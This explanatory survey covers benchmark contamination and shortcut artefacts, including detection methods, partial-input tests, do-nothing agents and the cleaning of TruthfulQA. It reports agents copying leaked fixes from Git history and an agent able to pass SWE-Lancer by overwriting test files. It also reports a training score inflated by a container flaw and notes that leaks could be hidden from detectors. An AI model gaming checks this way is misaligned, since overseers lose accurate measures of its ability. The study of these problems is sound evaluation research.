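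A model that copies an answer may also be able to work it out. Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed both routes, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One leading model solved 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

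This may also explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Jain's sealed rerun even though Datacurve had caught it reading the history. Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's own company, Cursor, lost 20.7 points, the most of any model.

Training can also reward copying. The AI company Poolside describes in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how a model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way, and staff traced the jump to a flaw in the containers.

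Evaluators can close these routes without changing the questions. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, explains that it replaced the Git history with a single commit and blocked GitHub's addresses. It warned that the official containers might still be open to the same exploits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the group runs that benchmark, describes a similar set-up that removes later history and blocks network access.

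Run-time leaks have a smaller and less certain effect on research agents that answer exam questions. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect at up to 4%. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, their agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions where its searches had not led to benchmark-related sites. But the two figures cover different sets of questions. On MedQA, the agent scored slightly higher on questions where its searches had not led to such sites (92.8%) than it did overall (91.3%), so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

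### How long leaked answers last

Developers can fix a run-time leak quickly, but a contaminated model has already been trained on the answers. Whether it retains them depends on how often they appeared in its training data and what training followed. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch on data that included test questions with their answers. They drew the questions from seven benchmarks, repeated some of them 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, and held 10,000 back for comparison.

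The table shows the models' accuracy after training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla ratio, after the model that made it popular.

| Parameters | Questions never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
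| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Even four copies added 6 to 16 points. Larger models gained more from the copies when trained on the same amount of text. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Training on more text reduced the gain. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no detectable effect at 15 times the ratio.

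This happens because the model forgets. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions only into the smallest model's second Chinchilla quota of text. The effect was still visible at every level of repetition after one more quota of clean text, but after five it had disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times. The new text had to be varied, because some of the effect remained when the model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than copies near the end.

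The effect of leaked answers also faded in a larger model, OLMo-7B, which is openly documented and has 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training steps, 87% of that increase had vanished. The effect was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two.

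Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies what earlier steps contributed by (1 − γλ). After *T* steps the remaining share is

(1 − γλ)^*T* ≈ e^(−γλ*T*).

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, e^(−3), or about 5%, remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula to estimate forgetting cautiously in training runs too expensive to repeat, and estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

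Leaked answers may not be "completely forgotten". *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the effect fades, but questions with 144 copies still had a significant advantage after five further quotas. Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another.

These experiments are also a poor guide to SWE-bench. In the experiments, test questions appeared a known number of times, usually followed by plenty of clean text. Code from a popular project can appear in many versions throughout the training data, and models retain text best when repetitions are spaced out in this way. If an answer leaks in the last stage of training, there may be little later text to displace it.

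### Detecting contamination from outside

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. The simplest method is verbatim completion, in which the tester gives a model the beginning of an item, or just its number, and compares the output with the hidden remainder. OpenAI's probing extended this method. A long exact match on an arbitrary detail is convincing evidence of contamination, but a failed match is only weak evidence against it, because the model may retain the answer without the exact wording, or may refuse to recite the text.

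Short matches between a model's output and a test answer need a baseline, because a model may produce them without having seen the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the file that needed fixing in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks. They also did so in up to 53% of tasks from outside the benchmark, where they may have been relying on the usual naming conventions. *Cross-Context Verification* itself proposes asking for the same solution in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will vary less than a reasoned one. However, answers could also vary little when a fault is easy and has one obvious repair.

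Likelihood-based tests use the probability that a model assigns to each token of an item. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so an unusually high average suggests that the model has seen the item. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, because an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few surprising words and a memorised one has fewer. Both tests need the token probabilities, which most commercial services withhold, and both can wrongly flag ordinary, predictable text as previously seen.

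An order test checks a whole benchmark file for contamination. The tester compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 99 random shuffles. If the questions have no natural order and the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate, which the other methods usually lack. But it also needs token probabilities, and it misses contamination from shuffled copies or from sources where each item appears separately. For example, a model could learn SWE-bench repairs from the projects' own code without seeing the benchmark's order.

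A twin test estimates the size of the effect. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had overfitted to the old ones, while the strongest models of the time lost little. The method needs only a model's answers, so it works on any model. But if the new problems are even slightly harder, every model will look contaminated. A twin also takes a lot of work to write, and it can leak like any other test once it is published.

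### How reinforcement learning hides the traces

Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning after they have learned from written examples, and this can erase the signals that likelihood-based tests depend on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by fine-tuning it on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detectors could tell these questions from the other half.

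Some tests for leaked answers worked at first. Three that use only the model's own probabilities had an average AUC of 0.73, and a fourth, which also requires knowledge of the kind of data the model trained on, reached 0.89. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, these figures fell to 0.58 and 0.80. With more training, the first three performed close to chance.

Most of the score inflation from contamination remained after reinforcement learning. Contamination had raised average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 45.6%. An uncontaminated model that went through the same process scored 40.5%, so the leak still added about 5 points.

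The cause seems to be clipping, a common feature of these training methods that limits how far a single answer can change the model. According to the researchers, clipping mainly restrains unusual correct answers, which are more common on unfamiliar questions. The model then becomes more confident on those questions, and its probabilities for seen and unseen items converge. In support of this, one detector's AUC fell by 0.14 with the standard method, GRPO, but by only 0.02 without clipping. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination either.

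Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to find. When the team fine-tuned advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked answers at this stage, scores rose sharply, but most detectors did little better than chance. The models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. The team deliberately contaminated fairly small models, so the experiments show that developers could hide a leak, not that any have.

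Questions can also leak into models during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors are poor at catching this. It proposes Self-Critique, which looks for signs that the model's reasoning has narrowed to a fixed path, and reports an improvement in AUC of up to 30%. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal layers instead, and also reports better detection than methods based on output alone. LaRA needs access to the model's parameters, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Leaks during reinforcement learning may affect scores less, since Wang, Li and colleagues found no significant gain from them after a short training run.

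### Private tests and saturation

Keeping test questions private is one response to leaks that are hard to detect. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) question how much this helps. They studied 60 language model benchmarks and found that private ones had saturated about as much as public ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and the test can no longer tell them apart.

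Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error.

An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Whether the questions were public made no reliable difference.

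The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Each one changes the private saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The index also depends on a debatable choice to treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating. If the top scores on a 400-question test range from 86% to 90%, the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Counting all 400 questions would lower it to about 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category.

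A private benchmark can saturate without being contaminated. Models may have learned the skill it measures, as the researchers point out, or developers may have tuned their models to its format without seeing any of the questions. The study suggests that a private test will not stay useful indefinitely, but it provides no evidence that private questions leak as often as public ones.

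## Tests that reveal shortcuts and faulty questions

A person who checks a benchmark one question at a time can easily miss a cue, because it is a pattern across many questions and each question may look fine alone. Researchers look for cues by hiding or changing part of the input and measuring how the score changes. To find faulty questions and graders, they run agents that should fail, and look for questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong.

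### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test hides the part of each item needed to answer it and checks whether a model still beats chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which the researcher chooses which part of the input to keep and cuts every training and test item down to that part. The researcher then trains a new model on the reduced training set and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. This accuracy is usually compared with that of a program that always gives the most common answer.

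The test became widely known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. In this task, a model judges one sentence (the hypothesis) against another (the premise). SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, used photo captions as premises. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

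Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with a baseline of 35%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To write a sentence that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a false one, they used words like "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence mentioned "animals outdoors",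 and both words were among the strongest cues for that label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one, a set of questions about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%.

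### Choices-only tests

The equivalent test for multiple-choice questions hides the question and leaves the answer options. Language models can take this test without retraining, because a researcher can ask them to choose an option. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The largest gap was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style may reveal which ending is correct.

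*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) shows how much benchmarks differ. Song and Park replaced every word of each question with a blank marker but kept the four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the average accuracy of three small open models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Full item | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 91.4% | 40.5% |
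| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 83.4% | 26.7% |

Stronger models do better still. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) report in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that GPT-5 chose the right answer to 55.7% of ARC questions when shown only the answer choices.

### What a high score proves

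A high partial-input score shows that a model can answer many of the items without the hidden part, but the model may have used knowledge of the world rather than a cue. Poliak and colleagues made this distinction in 2018, and it matters more for today's models, which contain much more of that knowledge than a word-counting classifier.

Suppose a model sees only the answer options to a question, which are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and pick the soda can for that reason. Both routes give the same answer, but the second uses much of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

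The 2025 study looked for these strategies in the written reasoning of three models. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the question. When they reconstructed an ARC question, their version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they then answered correctly, and 9% if they answered wrongly. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

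*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into a rule. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer and their guess does not match the real question. GPT-5, which judged whether the questions matched, agreed with a human annotator on 82% of items, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". The rule is stricter than a raw choices-only score, but it still counts some legitimate reasoning as a shortcut. For example, a model can use real knowledge to rule out three false statements and pick the true one without being able to guess the question.

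### Why a low score does not clear a benchmark

A low score shows only that one model found no usable pattern in one part of the input, and a better model may find one. On SNLI, the word-counting classifier scored 67.0%, but Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% from the same sentences with BERT, a pretrained language model.

A pattern may also be visible only when the premise and hypothesis are read together. A version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence demonstrates this. If the premise contained code word A, for instance, then B in the hypothesis meant that the hypothesis followed from the premise, F that it contradicted the premise, and D that it did neither. Every code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone gave no information about the label. A model could get a perfect score from the pairs of code words without understanding either sentence.

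The original SNLI contains weaker patterns of this kind. When the researchers gave BERT the hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". A person would see no contradiction, but captions that mention a camera often describe someone smiling at it.

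### Paired tests

Partial-input tests measure how well a model can score on a benchmark using only part of each item, but a model that reads the whole item may not use the same cue. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting SNLI into items their partial-input classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues, but the items in the first group could also have been easier for other reasons.

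A paired test gives the same model two versions of an item that differ in one respect. If only the cue changes, the right answer stays the same, and the model's answer should too. If only the content changes, and the right answer with it, the model's answer should also change. In the earlier two-feature example, where the cue outweighs the real feature, reversing the cue would change every answer and reversing the real feature would change none. A model that had learned only the real feature would show the opposite pattern. A partial-input test would give 95% in both cases because it doesn't use the model being evaluated.

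Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose items that a partial-input or word-counting classifier had got right. They left the sentence with the cue unchanged and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which put the girl in a lush green field. The edited premise put her in the Sahara.

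RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary SNLI, gave the new correct label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 16% for a word-counting model that also saw both sentences. So RoBERTa was using the premise, but it was less accurate than on the ordinary test, where it scored 91%, and it got only 42% right when the label changed from "neither" to "follows". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might ignore the context, not evidence that they do. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models given the full input still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

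Changing only the cue can confirm a suspected shortcut. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

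Editing a question can make it invalid. Song and Park replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should have made the right answer obvious, and reviewed 30 questions that models still got wrong. The replacement had caused 21 of these failures. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions may have had faults of their own, such as a wrong answer key. People therefore need to check edited questions before drawing conclusions from them.

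### Holdouts by source and topic

A holdout by source or topic keeps every item from one publisher, author or subject out of training and uses those items as the test. Unlike a random split, it can distinguish a general rule from one that works only for the sources in the training set, provided that the cue the model relies on differs between the training and test items. In Verma's audit of the ISOT news collection, a split by subject exposed weaknesses that a split by date did not.

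Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, applied the idea to how benchmark authors construct test items. In fact-verification tasks, a model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. To produce insufficient evidence, benchmark authors might insert a fixed "no evidence" marker, pick an unrelated passage, or find a passage on the right topic that lacks the crucial fact.

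The researchers trained a model called DeBERTa on one kind of insufficient evidence and tested it on the others. After training with the fixed marker, it recognised insufficient evidence perfectly when the test used the same marker, with an F1 of 1. Its F1 was zero when the evidence was on topic but incomplete, because it had learned to spot the marker. On 54 incomplete passages that human reviewers had checked, it recognised none as insufficient and judged most of them to support the claim. A model trained on similar passages recognised 69% of the 54 as insufficient.

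Scores can also drop on a holdout for reasons other than shortcuts, such as harder items or the change in label mix that affected Verma's split by subject. Qiu and colleagues ruled out a change in labels by using the same numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient items in every test. They also kept all versions of a claim on the same side of the split, so that a model could not recognise a claim from training. Some difficult items still had to be discarded, because reviewers found that about 11% of 250 passages chosen as insufficient actually settled the claim or had some other problem.

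### Do-nothing agents

An agent benchmark gives a model tools and a task, such as changing a customer's booking, and the grader usually checks the state of the system afterwards. Running an agent that does not attempt the task serves the same purpose as hiding the question from a model. If that agent passes, the grader is rewarding something other than the ability under test.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of the benchmark's tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the fare rules forbid it. An agent should look up the booking and refuse. But the grader mainly checks that the database is unchanged at the end, so the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An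 agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some tasks that the do-nothing agent passed.

Suppose an agent takes no action on the impossible airline tasks and completes half of the others. Its score is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.69, which looks like success on more than two thirds of the work. On the impossible tasks, the grader gives the same credit whether the agent checked the fare rules or stopped without checking them.

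Another trivial agent outputs everything in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because for some questions the grader only searches the reply for the expected text. WebArena, a test of using websites, has a similar weakness, and the language model that grades some of its tasks accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". On the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent can score 100% without solving any task by overwriting the test files. The files are in a password-protected archive, but the agent can replace its contents without the password.

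These results come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up and applied to ten popular benchmarks. They recommend that developers report the scores of trivial agents alongside those of real ones. They also recommend an automatic solver that should pass every task, to reveal tasks that are impossible by mistake, which a do-nothing agent can't do. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

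Ordinary agents' results can also reveal a fault. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, the team noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could reach the server directly. Success rates fell by 10% once the team blocked direct access.

### Response statistics

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, search for suspicious patterns like this in a table that records which models got which questions right. They start from a common practice, which is to sum up a model's performance in its average score. This makes sense if the benchmark measures one underlying ability. If the total score also captures everything the answers reveal about that ability, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty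 *z* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *z*))).

This is the Rasch model, which comes from the study of human exams. For a question with *z* = 0, a model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of being right and a model with θ = −1 has a 27% chance. Higher ability improves the odds on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, and a question that breaks this pattern may be faulty.

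The method uses three statistics, none of which should be negative for a sound question. The first is the question's average tetrachoric correlation with all the other questions. This correlation measures whether models that get one question right tend to get another right, assuming that each answer depends on whether a hidden, continuous quantity passes a threshold. The second, the scalability coefficient, adds up how strongly the question varies together with the others and compares the total with what chance would produce. The third, the item-total correlation, measures whether models that get the question right tend to have higher overall scores.

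Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a benchmark, and only the last two get a certain question right. The average score is 70, so the models' distances from it are 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average on the question is 0.4, and the distances are −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying each pair and adding up the results gives −8 − 4 + 0 − 6 − 12 = −30. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the scores and 1.2 for the question, so the item-total correlation is

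−30 / √(1,000 × 1.2) ≈ −0.87.

Such a result can occur when a grader penalises the better models' style. One question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices in that form.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. Two benchmarks covered mathematics, three covered medicine, and the others covered AI safety, Thai school and professional exams, elementary science and a mix of five academic subjects. For each benchmark, reviewers examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault, meaning ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a grading error. On GSM8K, the reviewers found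 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

Such faults can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. The strongest models all score close to the maximum on it, so a few wrongly marked answers can move a model many places.

A negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because benchmarks often measure more than one ability, and a valid question may depend on one that the strongest models lack. In a test that is mostly mathematics, a sound question about Thai poetry might favour a model that knows Thai well but is poor at arithmetic. The statistics would flag that question, and deleting it would make the benchmark narrower without making it more accurate.

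Chance can also produce a negative result when there are few models. In the example above, if luck alone decided which two models got the question right, the bottom two would do so one time in ten. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

The statistics miss some faults. If a wrong answer key makes every model fail a question, scores on that question don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. The statistics are also poorly suited to finding shortcuts. In the 2024 choices-only tests, larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones without seeing the question. When strong models exploit a cue more often than weak ones, the question shows the positive correlation expected of a sound question.

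Language models can help with the review by reading the questions, the answer key and some sample answers. When OpenAI's o1 did this for the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were invalid. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader, which made them unusually easy to find. *BenchMarker* sets a harder task, in which a model checks each question against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams. On AI benchmarks, GPT-5's judgments matched those of human reviewers 81% of the time, compared with 74% for a program that never reports a flaw. On exams written for students, where flaws are rarer, GPT-5 matched the reviewers less often than that program did, 87% of the time compared with 93%.

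## Removing artefacts from a test set, and what the removal leaves

Researchers who find a cue in a benchmark can delete the affected items, rewrite them or change the test's format. Each repair can remove the known cue, but it may also leave other cues in place or introduce new ones. Both problems appear in the history of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

### The two-option version of TruthfulQA

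OpenAI's *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a test of 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Models originally wrote their own answers, and people or a program marked them using several correct and incorrect reference answers. Many of these references were paraphrases of one another, to cover different wordings.

A multiple-choice version reused the reference answers, with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones for each question. At first, researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer. Later users showed models all the options at once, so options that paraphrased each other became a cue. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Because these mean the same thing and only one option can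 be right, a model can rule out both.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja combined this trick with picking the odd one out. They calculated that the two tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question, but the program they wrote to apply them reached about 67%.

The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025). They selected the incorrect answers by hand and matched them to the correct ones in format and length where possible. They also argued that older scores were probably valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list. If the extra options had helped models find the answer, capable models should have done better with the full list.

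This comparison could reveal heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 80% with two options and 68% with five. If the tricks raise its success at guessing among five options from 20% to 45%, its five-option score rises to 78%. The tricks have inflated that score by ten points, but the model still does better with two options. Lin and colleagues recommended the new version anyway, in case future models exploited the old one. A reader commented under the announcement that a heuristic or two might remain.

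Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which they call TruthfulQA v2, where guessing would give 50%. The correct and incorrect answers therefore still differed in ways that a model could learn. But Qwen3-4B was trained on other items from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that models use these differences in an ordinary test.

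A repair to the HellaSwag benchmark also fell short. It kept only a subset of the questions, called GoldenSwag, on which untrained models were less able to answer from the options alone. But after training on the options, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. In a summary of their work, *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, Chandak and colleagues say that both repairs made the problem worse. The HellaSwag scores support this directly, but the TruthfulQA repair is harder to judge because the number of options changed too.

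### A probe with six surface features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for differences that a person could name. They took the 790 questions in the two-option file and reduced each of the 1,580 answers to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedging words, such as "usually" or "might"
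- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- what share of its words are distinct, which falls when words repeat

They then trained a logistic regression, the weighted sum from the earlier two-feature example, to label each answer true or false. On questions outside its training set, it was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715. The 68.9% is not directly comparable with Qwen3-4B's 83%, because Qwen3-4B saw both options together and had to pick one.

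Most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

### How Audit-Prune chooses what to delete

Namjoo and colleagues then developed Audit-Prune, an algorithm that deletes the answer pairs that contribute most to the imbalance. For each feature, it uses the weight *β* learned by the logistic regression and two gaps. The pair gap *g* is the value for the correct answer minus the value for the incorrect one. The dataset gap *G* is the average of *g* over all remaining pairs. Both gaps are measured in standard deviations, so word counts and hedging rates are on the same scale.

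The score of pair *i* is a sum over the six features:

*b*ᵢ = Σ |*β*| × |*g*| × [*g* × *G* > 0]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore counts only if the pair leans the same way as the dataset.

Take a pair and just two features, with weights of 1.2 and 0.5. The pair gaps are 1.0 and −0.8, and the dataset gaps are 0.6 and 0.3. The pair follows the trend on the first feature and goes against it on the second, so

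*b*ᵢ = 1.2 × 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 1.2.

If the second pair's gap had been +0.8, the score would have been 1.6. A pair that goes against the trend on every feature scores zero, so the algorithm deletes it last.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all pairs and measure its AUC by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the questions and tests on the rest, in rotation. Both answers to a question stay in the same fifth.
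2. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, score every remaining pair and delete the one with the highest *b*ᵢ.
3. Recalculate the standard deviations, gaps, weights and AUC on the pairs that remain. Return to step 2 until the AUC is at or below the threshold.
4. Go through the deleted pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until a full pass restores none.

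Refitting matters because the best cue changes as pairs are deleted. Scoring the pairs only once and deleting them in that order never brought the AUC below 0.583. The restoration step puts back pairs that later deletions have made harmless. With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. The final AUC was 0.528, and the accuracy was 52.2%.

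The algorithm makes the best single deletion it can at each step, so it may not find the largest acceptable set. At a threshold of 0.55, a variant with a different scoring rule kept 559 pairs, compared with 492 for the standard rule.

### What an AUC of 0.528 guarantees

An AUC of 0.528 means that a logistic regression can barely tell true answers from false ones by these six features. Individual pairs still contain the cues, but the cues now point to the true answer about as often as to the false one. The pairs were chosen to achieve this balance, so the AUC is not an independent check.

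The named features can still carry information in combination, as the pairs of code words did in the altered version of SNLI. For example, the true answers might be split evenly between short ones with a negation and long ones without, and the false answers between short ones without a negation and long ones with one. A logistic regression on length and negation would then do no better than chance, but a more flexible model could get every answer right.

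The audit does not detect cues outside the six features, or cues that appear only when a model reads the question with the answer. The AUC also does not measure how well Qwen3-4B could do on the 476 pairs after training on options alone.

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether the cleaning helped by training classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the original pairs or the cleaned ones. On 131 new questions whose false answers had the negation, hedging and extra length typical of true ones, training on the cleaned pairs significantly improved the classifiers for five of the nine models. The score of the Llama-3.2-3B classifier rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was still following a misleading cue. On 131 ordinary factual questions, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine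 models.

The new questions were an extreme test, since a classifier that used only the six features got all of them wrong even after training on the cleaned set. This was presumably because the small remaining imbalance was in the same direction as the original one. Some of the false answers also read strangely. An automatic check of 111 pairs flagged 40 in which rewording might have changed the false answer's meaning, although the researchers checked every pair against written sources.

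Cleaning the test set changed model rankings only modestly. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the cleaned and full sets was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set.

### When negation belongs in the right answer

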